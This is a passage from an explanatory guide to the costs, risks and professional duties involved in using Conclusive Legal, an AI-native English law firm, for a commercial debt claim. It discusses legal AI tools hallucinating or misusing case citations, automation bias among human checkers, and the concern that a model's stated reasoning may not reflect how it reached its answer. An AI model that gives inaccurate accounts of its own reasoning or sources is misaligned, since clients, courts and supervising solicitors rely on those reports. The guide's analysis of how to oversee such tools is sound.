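Formal settlement offers, called Part 36 offers, matter even more. Suppose the group makes a Part 36 offer of £40,000, the workshop refuses it, and the judge awards £35,000 after a deduction for repairs. The workshop has won, but it would normally have to pay the group's costs from the time the offer expired. A client should therefore ask whether Conclusive's price includes advice on offers, because that advice could be worth more than any of the drafting.

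All this assumes that the group defends the claim. If it ignored the proceedings, the workshop could get judgment without a trial, but would usually recover only £130 in fixed legal costs plus the £3,000 issue fee. The workshop would then be £3,820 out of pocket after buying the £3,950 starter pack, although late payment law may let a business claim more from another business. Someone whose customer cannot dispute the debt but hasn't paid may do better to start with the letter alone.

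On the fast track the sums are smaller. The winner of a £20,000 claim at trial would recover £6,091 in costs in band 1, where a defended debt normally belongs, or £13,433 in band 3. The court fees would be £1,619. Legal Futures gives no Conclusive price for a whole fast track case, so a client would have to add up the stage prices on the firm's website.

The government intended fixed costs to make the risk of litigation predictable, but solicitors doubt that they have. The Law Society makes that complaint in the title of *Fixed recoverable costs regime is not delivering the certainty government promised* (2026). The main difficulty, according to the Law Society response quoted in Sedgwick (2026), is that judges often choose the track and band after the lawyers have done much of the work. If a judge later moves a case to another band, the new figures apply as if it had been there from the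 start. If the workshop's case moved to band 4 and it lost, it would owe about £53,700 instead of £37,020.

Irwin Mitchell's *Litigation risk in 2026* (2026) predicted a full review of the system towards the end of the year. According to Mills & Reeve, the earlier stocktake covered topics including inflation and the 20-page limit on expert reports. The published tables date from spring 2024. A claim normally keeps the figures in force when the court issues it, so any increase would mainly affect later claims.

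### How good the claim has to be

A claimant can combine these sums to find the lowest chance of winning at which a claim pays for itself on average. The calculation needs five amounts, shown here for the workshop in band 2:

- F, the firm's fee: £12,265
- D, disbursements, including the barrister: £12,334
- L, the costs the workshop owes if it loses: £37,020
- C, the money it wins: £60,000
- R, the costs and disbursements it recovers if it wins: £42,252

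If the workshop wins, it gains C + R − F − D, or £77,653. If it loses, it is down F + D + L, or £61,619, which is more than the invoice. The break-even chance, p, is the one at which the possible gain, multiplied by p, equals the possible loss, multiplied by 1 − p. Rearranging gives:

p = (F + D + L) / (C + R + L)

For the workshop, that is £61,619 divided by £139,272, or 44%. If the indemnity principle applied and the workshop recovered only the £24,599 it had spent, the figure would be 51%, so either way the workshop needs roughly an even chance of winning.

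The firm's fee affects the result less than a client might expect. Each extra £1,400 or so in fees raises the break-even chance by one percentage point. The opponent's costs are three times Conclusive's fee, and savings on drafting don't reduce them. A client comparing law firms should care at least as much about how honestly each one estimates the chance of winning as about its fee.

If the workshop expects the judge to deduct £25,000 for defects, C falls to £35,000 and R to £37,252, and the break-even chance rises to 56%. Disputes about quality often end in a partial win like this, so it would be unwise to put the full invoice into the formula.

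An average is also of limited use in judging a single case. A large company with dozens of unpaid invoices can afford to pursue every claim with a 55% chance of winning, but a small workshop with only one claim might close if it lost £61,619. Its director would sensibly want much better odds than 51%, particularly as the formula leaves out the weeks spent finding emails and preparing evidence.

### Early settlement and a defendant who cannot pay

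Most claimants hope to avoid trial. Suppose the group settles for £30,000, half the claim, soon after filing its defence, and each side pays its own costs. If the workshop has bought only the starter pack and paid the issue fee, it keeps £23,050. A trial with a 60% chance of a full win would bring it about £21,900 on average, including the doubtful surplus on costs. Settling therefore leaves the workshop slightly better off on average and avoids the risk of a heavy loss.

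A possible settlement also lowers the break-even chance. If there is a 50% chance of that £30,000 settlement, and the case otherwise goes to trial, the workshop needs only a 28% chance of winning the trial. This calculation makes weak claims look slightly better than they are, because a defendant who expects to win will seldom offer half the money.

Costs are worth negotiating too, since they build up quickly. Under the current band 2 figures, this is what one side would owe the other on a £60,000 claim, before disbursements and advocacy:

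| When the case ends | Fixed costs |
|---|---|
| By the time the defence arrives | Up to £8,762 |
| By the court's first directions | £15,149 |
| By the date for inspecting documents | £18,104 |
| By the exchange of witness statements and expert reports | £20,956 |
| By the pre-trial review | £25,085 |
| At trial | £29,550 |

The first figure is a maximum, and the court assesses what the work was reasonably worth. From then on the sum is fixed. If the case settles, the percentage applies to the agreed amount, so a £30,000 settlement before the first directions would carry £11,549 in costs if the group agreed to pay them. If each side pays its own costs instead, the workshop gives up that sum and its £3,000 issue fee, though this may still be the right choice.

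Insolvency has the opposite effect. If the restaurant group runs out of money, the workshop may win the case and collect little or nothing, but if it loses, it owes its own costs in full. To allow for this, the workshop can multiply C + R by the share of the judgment it expects to collect. If it expects to collect 50%, the break-even chance rises from 44% to 70%. If it expects to collect less than about 24%, the claim loses money on average even if the workshop is certain to win.

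The workshop should check the group's accounts and look for unpaid judgments against it before paying £1,195 for a letter, because both checks cost very little. Enforcing a judgment costs extra, and none of Conclusive's reported packages includes it. Since July 2026 the court has charged £82 for a writ that sends enforcement officers to seize goods, and £139 for an application to take money from the debtor's bank account. The officers and any solicitor charge separately.

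### The same case at an hourly rate

The usual alternative to a fixed price is to pay a solicitor by the hour. Judges assessing costs start from guideline rates. For a solicitor or legal executive with over four years' experience, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guideline hourly rates 2026* gives £247 an hour outside London and £262 to £393 in London. For those with over eight years' experience, the range is £288 to £579. Firms may charge more or less than these rates.

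At £247 an hour, £12,265 buys about 50 hours of work, and the £29,550 that a band 2 winner recovers for the same work would buy nearly 120. These figures are only a rough guide to how long such cases take. If an hourly firm spent 120 hours on the workshop's claim, its bill would be £29,640 and the break-even chance would be 57%. Conclusive's price would lower that chance to between 44% and 51%. The saving of about £17,400 is large for a small business, although it makes only a narrow range of additional claims financially worth bringing.

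Other firms' prices suggest that Conclusive is cheap for a whole case but fairly typical in price at the start of one. The London firm Saunders Law normally charges £1,500 to £4,000 before VAT for advice, a document review, a meeting and a letter of claim, according to its *Price Information*. The firm expects a barrister to charge another £1,500 to £3,500 for drafting court documents. Conclusive's £3,950 pack includes a letter of claim and particulars of claim, so it costs less than most combinations of those two fees, although Saunders' fee also covers a review of the client's documents.

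Tees Law charges £2,000 to £4,500 plus VAT to recover an undisputed debt of between £25,001 and £100,000. The price includes the letter, the claim and an application for judgment if the debtor does not respond. The price of Conclusive's pack is near the top of that range. Conclusive's offer becomes distinctive once the debtor disputes the claim. Tees may then agree a fixed fee for a single letter, but it charges by the hour for more extensive work.

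Chubb Bulleid's *Litigation/Dispute Resolutions Timescales & Fees* estimates that a whole dispute will cost £5,000 to £20,000, before VAT and disbursements, where the claim is worth £10,000 to £20,000 and may need an expert. Conclusive quotes a figure near the middle of that range for claims up to five times as large. Britton and Time Solicitors' *Pricing* describes a more common approach, which is not to offer fixed fees for litigation in normal circumstances.

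### When the case outgrows the price

Most firms avoid fixed fees in litigation because much of the work depends on what the opponent does. The restaurant group could counterclaim for replacement furniture, disclose 4,000 emails or ask the court for permission to use a second expert. Conclusive's price of £12,265 is for a "typical" case with two witness statements and one expert, and any of these steps would make the workshop's case less typical. If the judge moved the case to the multi-track, the published prices would no longer apply. Fixed recoverable costs would not apply either, so the workshop could owe the group much more if it lost.

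Neither Legal Futures nor Dino reports who pays for such extra work. Irwin Mitchell, a large national firm, says in *Our Prices* that it will either absorb the additional cost or agree an increase with the client. Britton and Time charges by the hour for unexpected work, after agreeing it with the client. If Conclusive also charged this way, its fixed price would be closer to an estimate, because only the charge for expected work would be fixed.

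The engagement letter should state what makes a stage larger than normal and how the firm would price the difference. The client should ask about correspondence with the opponent in particular, because the starter pack includes two follow-up letters and an aggressive opponent can easily provoke ten. The client should also ask how many disclosed documents the firm will read for the price, whether a solicitor attends the trial with the barrister, and whether the firm charges again if the court postpones the hearing.

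Unlike a solicitor who bills by the hour, a firm on a fixed fee also earns nothing extra for spending more time on careful work. If Conclusive spent 30 hours on the workshop's case, it would earn £409 an hour before overheads, but only £204 an hour if it spent 60.

This matters more at an AI-native firm than elsewhere. Once software produces the first draft in minutes, most of the remaining expense is the solicitor's time checking it, so the easiest way to increase profit is to cut the check short. The review prices suggest that the budget for checking could be tight. At the £247 guideline rate, £100 pays for about 24 minutes of a solicitor's time, or just under five minutes for each of the five extra pages. That is ample for a plain letter, but too little to look up and read three cases cited on a single page.

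The firm has reasons to resist the temptation. It could face negligence claims or disciplinary action whatever it charges, and as a new business it depends heavily on its reputation. Hourly billing does not guarantee careful work either. But reputation is a slow safeguard, because a client usually cannot tell a thorough check from a quick one until a judge or an opponent finds the mistake.

Staged prices offer more immediate protection, because a client who dislikes the work can leave before paying for the next stage. A single fee paid in advance would leave the client with little leverage. This is an advantage early in a case. The workshop could pay £1,195 for the letter, read the group's reply and drop the matter, and it would normally owe the group nothing.

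Once the court has issued the claim, a claimant who discontinues normally has to pay the defendant's costs up to the date of discontinuance. For the workshop, these would be £15,149 by the court's first directions and £20,956 by the exchange of expert reports, plus the group's disbursements. The workshop could continue the claim with a different firm, but the new solicitors would charge for reading the file.

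If the expert's report is bad for the workshop, dropping the claim would cost it about £24,000, including the fee of the group's expert. Going on to trial might cost another £9,300 for the remaining stages, the hearing fee and the barrister. On the same figures as before, the workshop would do better on average to continue unless its chance of winning had fallen below about 16%. Proposing that both sides walk away and pay their own costs would usually be better still.

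The most valuable time to stop is therefore before the claim form goes to the court. Conclusive's starter pack includes the letter, the claim form and the particulars of claim, and having already paid for these documents could encourage a client to carry on. The firm also earns more if the client continues. Before authorising Conclusive to issue the claim, the workshop should ask a solicitor for a written estimate of its chance of winning, with reasons, and compare it with the break-even chance. The second of the pack's two 90-minute calls would be a good time to ask.

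## Judging the work of the AI and the solicitor who checks it

A low-priced service is poor value if the particulars of claim it produces are wrong. Nobody outside Conclusive appears to have published a test of its documents, so a client has to judge them from the founder's account of the process, one test result she gave to a reporter, and research on other AI tools and other professions.

### From the first call to the finished document

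Suppose the furniture workshop's director has written the particulars of claim with a public chatbot and pays Conclusive to review them. According to Dino, after the opening call the firm's software compares the document with the court rules and looks for errors that are common in the firm's litigation experience. A disputes solicitor then reads, corrects and approves the document before the firm returns it.

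The software can check a claim against many of the court rules. For instance, a claimant who relies on a written contract should attach a copy, and one who wants interest has to state the basis for it. Omissions like these are easy to define, so software should detect them fairly reliably. But in a dispute over faulty chairs, the software can't use the rules to determine whether the joints were sound when the chairs left the workshop.

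If the workshop hands over the whole claim instead, the AI writes the first draft. Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that it acts as the junior lawyer "doing the grunt work", and that solicitors then go through the draft "meticulously" and make sure the client can put it into practice. She thinks strategy is the most valuable thing the firm provides.

Neither Dino nor Legal Futures says whether the software also checks its own drafts, or whether the solicitor reads a document before or after seeing the errors the software has flagged. A solicitor who sees the flagged errors first may concentrate on those and read the rest less carefully.

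### How a "document engine" works

Fitzgerald says the AI may use only the trusted sources in the firm's "proprietary document engine", which sits on top of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models. As a result, she says, there is "no room" for hallucinations. Her description fits a common technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which usually works like this:

1. The firm collects sources it trusts, such as statutes, court rules, judgments and its own templates, and software cuts them into short passages.
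2. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When a solicitor asks for a draft, the software converts the request in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
4. The frontier model receives those passages along with an instruction to write from them and cite them.
5. In some systems, ordinary software then looks up every citation in the draft and blocks any that is missing from the collection.

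Retrieval helps because it gives the model the text of the law, so the model relies less on its training. Mistakes can still occur at each stage. The collection may lack the leading case, or the search may return a passage about consumers when the buyer is a company. The model may also misread a passage or fill a gap from its training. Instructing it to use only the supplied text makes invention less likely but does not rule it out.

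A system that blocks unknown citations could come close to justifying "no room", but only for invented cases. It would not catch a false statement about the client's own dispute. If the draft gives the delivery date as 3 March and the signed delivery note gives 13 March, the model has made up a date, and checking the draft against a store of legal authorities would not reveal the error.

The document engine also has no influence over a draft the client wrote with another company's chatbot. Invented cases are therefore most likely to reach the firm through its review service, where the solicitor has the least time to find them.

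Fitzgerald has not publicly named the frontier model, listed the engine's sources, explained who updates the engine or said whether the system looks up citations automatically. The range of sources is particularly important because even large firms' AI tools lack access to some. Michael Kennedy, head of research and development at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told the Law Gazette that the firm's own AI model has no link to the two main commercial legal databases, and that Legora, a specialist product the firm also uses, does not have access to every source either.

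### Invented, misused and missed authorities

Suppose the workshop's terms of sale require the restaurant group to pay in full, without deducting anything for complaints. The workshop wants to argue that this clause defeats the group's defence. An AI draft could get the case law wrong in three ways.

| Error | Example | How a solicitor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The draft cites a Court of Appeal decision on an identical clause, but no such decision exists | Look up the citation, which takes a minute or two |
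| Misused authority | The draft cites *Schenkers v Overland Shoes*, a real decision from 1998, as proof that such clauses always bind a business | Read the judgment, in which the court upheld one clause because it was reasonable in the circumstances |
| Missed authority | The draft leaves out *Stewart Gill v Horatio Myer*, a 1992 decision in which the Court of Appeal found such a clause unreasonable | Research the question again from the start |

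The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026) tells solicitors to be assured that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. A solicitor who meets that standard will catch invented and misused authorities. Missed ones are harder to catch because nothing in the text refers to them. Solicitors must also draw the court's attention to relevant cases, but only those they know of, and a solicitor who relies on the AI's research may never come across *Stewart Gill*, though the restaurant group's lawyers probably would.

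A case decided in April 2026 shows how a misused authority can get past several people, even at a firm that, like Conclusive Legal, has solicitors between the AI and the court. *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (Herald, 2026) describes a small claim about the return of goods in which a paralegal used AI for the research. A consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents it covered. A director then filed a bundle containing a legal argument with her name at the end, which she claimed not to have reviewed. The cases cited were real, but their citations were wrong and they did not support the points made. The opposing barrister found the errors, and the judge referred two solicitors to the SRA.

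Checking the authorities is not enough. Patron (2026) argues in *AI in law firms* that an analysis can cite genuine cases correctly and still be wrong because it misreads the facts, applies the wrong legal test or overlooks the decisive point. Particulars of claim seldom cite many cases, so those prepared for Conclusive's clients are more likely to contain a wrong date or omit a contract term than to cite a fictitious judgment.

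### Measurements of other legal AI tools

In 2024 Magesh and colleagues, mainly Stanford researchers, put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies had advertised the tools, which retrieved real legal sources, as avoiding hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures include misused authorities as well as invented ones.

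These tools are now out of date, and their successors did better in later tests. In February 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, compared four legal products with lawyers. On questions about the contents of documents, the best product scored 94.8% and the lawyers 70.1%. The lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), scoring 79.7% against 65% for the best product. Conclusive's reviews probably need both skills, since the software has to find the fault and somebody has to write the correction.

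Vals then tested legal research in October 2025, with about 200 questions on American law. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%. The specialist products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Companies could choose whether to enter their products, so the results may make the industry's products look better than they are. English law may also be harder for tools built mainly for the American market.

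A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, also from 2025, is closer to Conclusive's arrangement because it measured people working with AI. In the trial, 127 American law students each did six legal tasks, some without AI, some with a general reasoning model from OpenAI and some with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. The students worked faster with either tool, and the quality of their work generally improved. Their work contained more hallucinations with the general model than without AI, but roughly the same number with Vincent as without AI.

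The trial supports Fitzgerald's decision to add retrieval to a general model, but not her claim that this leaves "no room" for hallucinations. The students were less experienced than her solicitors, and the models have improved a great deal since the trial, so Conclusive's error rate may well be lower than any of these figures, but they cannot show how much lower.

The more recent numbers are counts of failures. Herald, who works for the legal software supplier Access Legal, reported in October 2026 that the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 81 confirmed or suspected cases of AI hallucination in UK courts. A worldwide database held 2,149 cases. Nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these counts. As Patron points out, they also leave out analysis that was plausible and properly cited but wrong, because no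 one noticed the mistake.

### The test with 152 planted issues

Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that in one test the system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document, or 99.3%. This is the only published measurement of the system, and it comes from the founder. Legal Futures does not report who planted the issues, what they were or whether anyone outside the firm took part.

Even a well-run test of this size leaves a wide range of possible miss rates. If the 152 issues were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% (one fault missed in several thousand) to 3.6% (one in 28).

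The issues were probably not independent, though, since they were all in one document. A system that can spot one missing date can usually spot others. If the 152 issues were variations on 20 kinds of mistake, the test was closer to one with 20 questions, and one miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 25%.

A good checker must also raise few false alarms, and Legal Futures does not report how many Conclusive's system raised. A program that flagged every sentence would have found all 152 issues but been useless. If Conclusive's system raised 300 flags to find 151 real faults, the solicitor would have had to read and dismiss 149 false alarms, and people who see many false alarms tend to start dismissing real ones.

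Perhaps the most serious weakness is that people can only plant faults they have thought of. Suppose 90 of every 100 faults in real documents are of kinds the test covered, and the system misses 0.66% of those. If it also misses half of the other ten, it misses 5.6 of every 100 faults, more than eight times the measured rate. If the firm took the planted faults from the list of common errors it built into the software, the test mainly showed that the software can apply the list.

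The test also did not directly measure drafting. Writing particulars that state the workshop's best case is a different task from finding a fault in someone else's. If the same model writes a draft and then checks it, it may miss a misunderstanding for the same reason it made it. The test did not measure strategy either, such as whether to sue at all or accept £30,000. Fitzgerald considers strategy the most valuable part of the service.

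A solicitor's check should reduce the number of faults that get through. The calculation is:

faults left = N × m × (1 − c)

N is the number of faults at the start, m is the share that the AI misses, and c is the share of those missed faults that the solicitor catches. The formula assumes that the solicitor correctly fixes everything the AI flags. Of 1,000 faults, the AI would miss about 7 at the measured rate and 36 at the upper end of the 95% interval. The table shows how many of these the solicitor would also miss.

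| Share the solicitor catches | Faults left at the measured rate | Faults left at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 7 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 |
| 20% | 5 | 29 |

A client would find it more useful to know the chance that their own case is affected. If the documents in the workshop's claim initially contained 20 faults and the solicitor caught half of those the AI missed, the chance that at least one survived would be about 6% at the measured rate and 30% at the upper bound. Most surviving faults would be harmless, but one at a critical point could lose the case.

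### How well people catch what software misses

The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the true rate for solicitors reviewing AI drafts of court documents. In the late 1990s the American researcher Raymond Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to find them. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and teams of three found 83%. If the students' oversights had been unrelated, teams of three would have found 95%, so teammates must have tended to overlook the same errors.

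The same is probably true of an AI and a solicitor. A fault that the software misses is likely to be subtle, and people miss subtle faults more often too. The lower rows of the table may therefore be more realistic than the first.

Wrong advice from a computer can also mislead people who would have been right on their own, an effect researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Reading a scan is unlike reading a pleading, but it seems reasonable to expect that experience also partly protects solicitors. That is a good reason to ask which of Conclusive's lawyers will do the check.

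Better software can make the checker's job harder by making errors rarer. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A solicitor who has read 50 clean drafts in a row will probably read the next one less suspiciously. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A law firm could similarly plant errors in its drafts, provided it removed them before the drafts left the office.

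Worrying about errors does not seem to be enough. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the share of lawyers concerned about AI errors and hallucinations has risen to 83%, yet one in ten depend on AI.

Checking also takes time, and Conclusive's prices allow more time for some services than others. At the guideline rate of £247 an hour, the £3,950 starter pack pays for 16 hours. Strategy calls take three of those, leaving 13 for three letters, a claim form and the particulars. That should be enough for a careful solicitor, especially one who starts from a decent draft.

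The review service leaves the solicitor less time. The £595 price for a court document pays for about two hours and 25 minutes, including the 15-minute call. If the solicitor needs 15 minutes to open each cited judgment, read the relevant passage and see whether later courts have followed it, six authorities take an hour and a half. That leaves 40 minutes for everything else, such as comparing the document with the contract and writing corrections. A £295 review leaves 57 minutes after the call, which is less than the six authorities would take. The firm could accept a lower return on difficult reviews, or quote more for them, since Dino gives £595 only as a starting price.

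### What the SRA and the Law Society expect

The SRA's August notice sets out the results it wants and lets each firm decide how to check AI output. Relying on an AI tool would not be a suitable defence for placing false citations before a court. The SRA also accepts that many firms use AI safely, so its position is compatible with Conclusive's business, but a solicitor who approved drafts without reading them would be taking a serious professional risk.

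The notice is stricter about confidentiality. Solicitors should enter client information into an AI system only if suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. They should satisfy themselves that no unauthorised outsider can see the information, that nobody trains a model on it without explicit authorisation, and that the supplier does not keep it longer than necessary. The SRA warns that paid tools can fail these tests too. Conclusive should be able to show a client its terms with the supplier of its frontier model.

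The SRA may soon be more specific about checking. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the SRA proposed changes to its statement of what every solicitor must be able to do. Solicitors doing legal research would have to check AI output against primary sources, such as judgments and statutes, and supervisors would have to oversee the use of technology as well as people.

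The Law Society published a long practice note on AI on 21 October. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reports that it warns solicitors about automation bias and suggests treating AI output as sceptically as they would the work of a trainee or junior colleague. How much a human is involved should depend on the risk. Patron similarly suggests sorting tasks by the consequences of an error. On that approach, the workshop's covering letter needs a quick comparison with the file, while advice on whether to sue needs a solicitor to test the reasoning.

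The Law Society also wants clients to understand where a firm uses AI to help provide their advice. A firm is unlikely to need formal consent to use AI in a secure system that does not train on client data, but it probably does need consent to train a model on confidential information. Solicitors who charge by the hour cannot bill for time AI saved. That rule has no direct equivalent for fixed fees, so Conclusive can keep the money its software saves unless competition forces it to lower its prices.

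### The records a firm should keep

The SRA's code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions. The SRA said its updated supervision guidance covers how a solicitor can demonstrate responsibility for delegated work through "direction, management supervision and control". The firm should record the drafts, corrections and approvals, as well as the model version, the sources the model retrieved and the judgments the solicitor opened.

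Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures, thinks records like these would come too late to satisfy the SRA, because checking output is reactive. She expects the regulator to ask why the firm chose the system, what risks it identified when buying it and what it understood about where the data goes. She is probably right that a firm without answers would look badly run. But a client should care more about the corrections, because a well-documented purchase does not help someone whose particulars contain the wrong delivery date.

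Good records would also let Conclusive estimate how many errors it misses, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. Two solicitors could review the same AI drafts without seeing each other's notes. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Because people tend to overlook the same errors, the number left is probably higher, but the estimate would still be more informative than another test with planted faults.

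### Panasar's "systemic risk"

Raj Panasar, the founder of LawFairy, doubts that ordinary supervision can cope with generative AI. In Legal Futures' *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector* (2026), he says a partner can usually tell when something is wrong with a trainee's memo because the citations are thin, the reasoning is hesitant or the drafting becomes clumsy. He argues that language models remove those signs because they write just as fluently and confidently when they are wrong. He compares their spread through the profession to "a spear phishing campaign at scale", after the fraudulent emails that criminals tailor to a particular victim. Some lawyers will do the hard work of spotting the errors, while others will wrongly believe they have done it.

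Panasar has a commercial interest in this argument, since LawFairy's software follows fixed decision paths and uses no generative AI. The comparison with phishing is also overdone, because a model that misreads a judgment isn't trying to deceive anyone. But Patron makes the same point about missing signs of doubt, describing a supervising partner who checks six genuine citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs the note without testing it.

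If they are right, the Law Society's comparison with a trainee sets too low a standard, and so does Fitzgerald's description of the AI as a junior lawyer. A supervisor can read a trainee's work selectively because its weak points tend to show. With an AI draft, the solicitor has to choose what to check by how much it matters to the case, however polished the draft looks. Panasar also warns against trusting the reasoning a model gives for its answer, which may not reflect how it got there. A solicitor should therefore read a cited judgment itself rather than rely on the model's explanation of why it helps.

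Others in the profession see less that is new here, although they were not replying to Panasar. Karen Jacks of the law firm Bird & Bird told the Law Gazette that supervision is part of legal practice with or without AI, and that someone can always misinterpret something. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, said professionals could face negligence claims for failing to use AI, according to Rose. The Law Society, however, knows of no existing or planned duty on solicitors to use it.

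Better models could also reduce the overall danger even if their mistakes are harder to see. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors and a solicitor catches 80% of them, leaving 20. A newer model makes 25, but the solicitor catches only 40% of them, leaving 15. The client is better off with the newer model. If the solicitor caught only 10%, about 22 would remain and the client would be slightly worse off. Panasar's argument therefore depends on how quickly solicitors' catch rates fall as the models improve. Firms could measure this but apparently have not.

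### Questions to put to the firm

The opening call is a good time to ask about checking, and a firm that does it properly should find these questions easy:

- **Who planted the 152 issues, and how many false alarms did the system raise?** A convincing answer would include a list of the kinds of issue and the one that the system missed. The client should also ask whether the firm has repeated the test since it last changed its model.
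- **Does a solicitor open every judgment cited in my documents?** "The system verifies them" is a weak answer, because software that confirms a case exists may not notice that it fails to support the argument.
- **Who looks for cases that help the other side?** The solicitor should do some research outside the firm's document engine, at least on any point that could decide the claim.
- **What will you compare the facts with?** For the workshop, the answer should include the order, the terms of sale, the delivery notes and the emails about the glue.
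- **Can I see the solicitor's corrections?** A marked-up copy shows how much the solicitor changed. A clean draft may need few changes, but a client who never sees any over several long documents should ask how the solicitor tested them.
- **What happens if my document needs more time than the price allows?** If the firm limits the review, it should put in writing what the solicitor did not check.

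The client should also check every document against their own records before approving it, because they have first-hand knowledge of the events that the AI and the solicitor lack. The workshop's director, for example, knows when the chairs arrived and what the restaurant manager said about them.

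## Who answers for an AI-drafted document in court

When a court document contains an invented case or a wrong date, the judge holds the person who signed or filed it responsible, even if software wrote the first draft. With Conclusive, that person may be a solicitor or the client, depending on which service the client bought.

### One claim, run two ways

Suppose the furniture workshop sues the restaurant group for its £60,000. It could hand Conclusive the whole case, or its director could write the particulars of claim with a chatbot, pay Conclusive to review them and then file them alone.

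| | Conclusive runs the case | The workshop buys a review |
|---|---|---|
| On the court record | Conclusive | The workshop, as a litigant in person |
| Signs the statement of truth on the particulars | The director, or a solicitor on the workshop's behalf | The director |
| Watches the deadlines | Conclusive | The workshop |
| Answers to the court for a false citation | The solicitor, and any barrister who relied on it | The workshop |
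| Can claim against the firm for a mistake | The workshop, for any part of the case | The workshop, for mistakes within the scope of the review |

A firm goes on the record by giving its own address for documents in the case. It stays on the record until someone files a notice of change, which matters to a client who pays stage by stage. If the workshop stopped using Conclusive halfway through, it would have to tell the court and the restaurant group that it was acting for itself, or their letters would keep going to the firm. Conclusive's starter pack includes a claim form, but neither Legal Futures nor Dino reports whether the firm or the client issues it. The client should ask, because whoever issues the claim will normally be on the record.

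The director answers for the facts under either arrangement. Particulars of claim need a statement of truth. The signatory confirms that they believe the facts are true and acknowledges that making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. A solicitor can sign for the workshop, but is then confirming the workshop's belief, not their own, and should explain the consequences before signing.

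In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English decision on false citations, the High Court explained that negligence is not enough for contempt. The person must know that the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true. A director who overlooks a wrong delivery date in an AI draft therefore does not risk prison, though the group's barrister may well raise the error at trial. A director who signs without reading the draft is at greater risk, because it is hard to claim an honest belief in facts one has never read.

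The two arrangements differ most over deadlines. If Conclusive is on the record and misses one, the workshop's claim suffers, but the workshop may be able to sue the firm. After a review, the workshop has to track the deadlines itself. For example, it must serve the claim form within four months of issue. The particulars are due within 14 days of serving the claim form, and still within those four months.

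Judges make little allowance for people without lawyers. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), a man representing himself emailed his claim form to the other side's solicitors just before it expired, without checking that they accepted service by email. They did not, and by then he was too late to start again. The Supreme Court refused by three to two to treat the email as valid service. A company also needs the judge's permission for an employee to speak for it at trial.

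### What a solicitor owes for part of a case

A limited retainer is an agreement for a lawyer to do only part of a case. The main authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Minkin v Lesley Landsberg (Practising As Barnet Family Law)* (2015), which arose from a divorce.

Sharon Minkin, an accountant, agreed a financial settlement with her husband in 2009. Her first solicitors told her it did not seem satisfactory, but she went ahead. A judge refused to approve the couple's draft order, partly because it left out details of the husband's debts. Minkin then asked another solicitor, Lesley Landsberg, to put the order into proper form. Landsberg did so and the court approved it. Minkin came to regret the settlement and sued Landsberg for failing to warn her that it might be unfair and that nobody had investigated her husband's means. She lost at trial and on appeal.

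Lord Justice Jackson held that a solicitor must carry out the agreed tasks and give any advice "reasonably incidental" to them. The amount of advice depends on the client. An experienced businessperson will not want to pay to hear what they already know, while an inexperienced client will expect a warning about risks they cannot see but a solicitor can. He also agreed with an earlier judge that a solicitor who notices a risk while doing the agreed work must mention it. Solicitor and client can agree to narrow these duties, preferably in writing, because a court may not accept that an unwritten limit existed. Landsberg had not put her limit in writing, but the trial judge believed her account of the meeting.

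The usual time limit for a contract claim is six years. If the workshop's particulars show that it delivered the furniture almost six years ago, Conclusive's solicitor ought to warn the workshop to hurry, even though it asked only for a review. The solicitor would probably not have to investigate whether the restaurant group could pay, or ask for emails the workshop had not sent.

It is harder to say whether the solicitor should mention that the claim looks too weak to bring. *Minkin* protects Conclusive less here than it first appears to, because the judges relied on the client being a capable professional who had already taken advice on the merits from another firm. A director who has consulted only a chatbot has had no such advice, and a court might well decide that a short warning was incidental to the review.

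Devereux Chambers, a set of barristers, contrast *Minkin* with *Padden v Bevan Ashford*, in which the client won. She had signed documents hoping to prevent a prosecution, and her solicitors had failed to tell her that this was very unlikely to work. She proved that she would not have signed if she had known.

Later decisions have mostly favoured solicitors. In *Seery v Leathes Prior* (2017), a man sued the solicitors who had acted in settling a claim against his former partners. He lost because they had no clear duty to give the advice he said was missing. In *Lyons v Fox Williams* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that solicitors hired to advise on a claim under one insurance policy did not also have to advise on a claim under another.

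Lady Justice King's policy reason in *Minkin* was that solicitors would stop accepting modest drafting jobs if those jobs carried a duty to advise on the whole case, and people who could not afford full representation would then get no help at all. She is surely right, as nobody could offer a review for a few hundred pounds on those terms. But limiting the duty leaves clients to find out for themselves what the fee does not cover.

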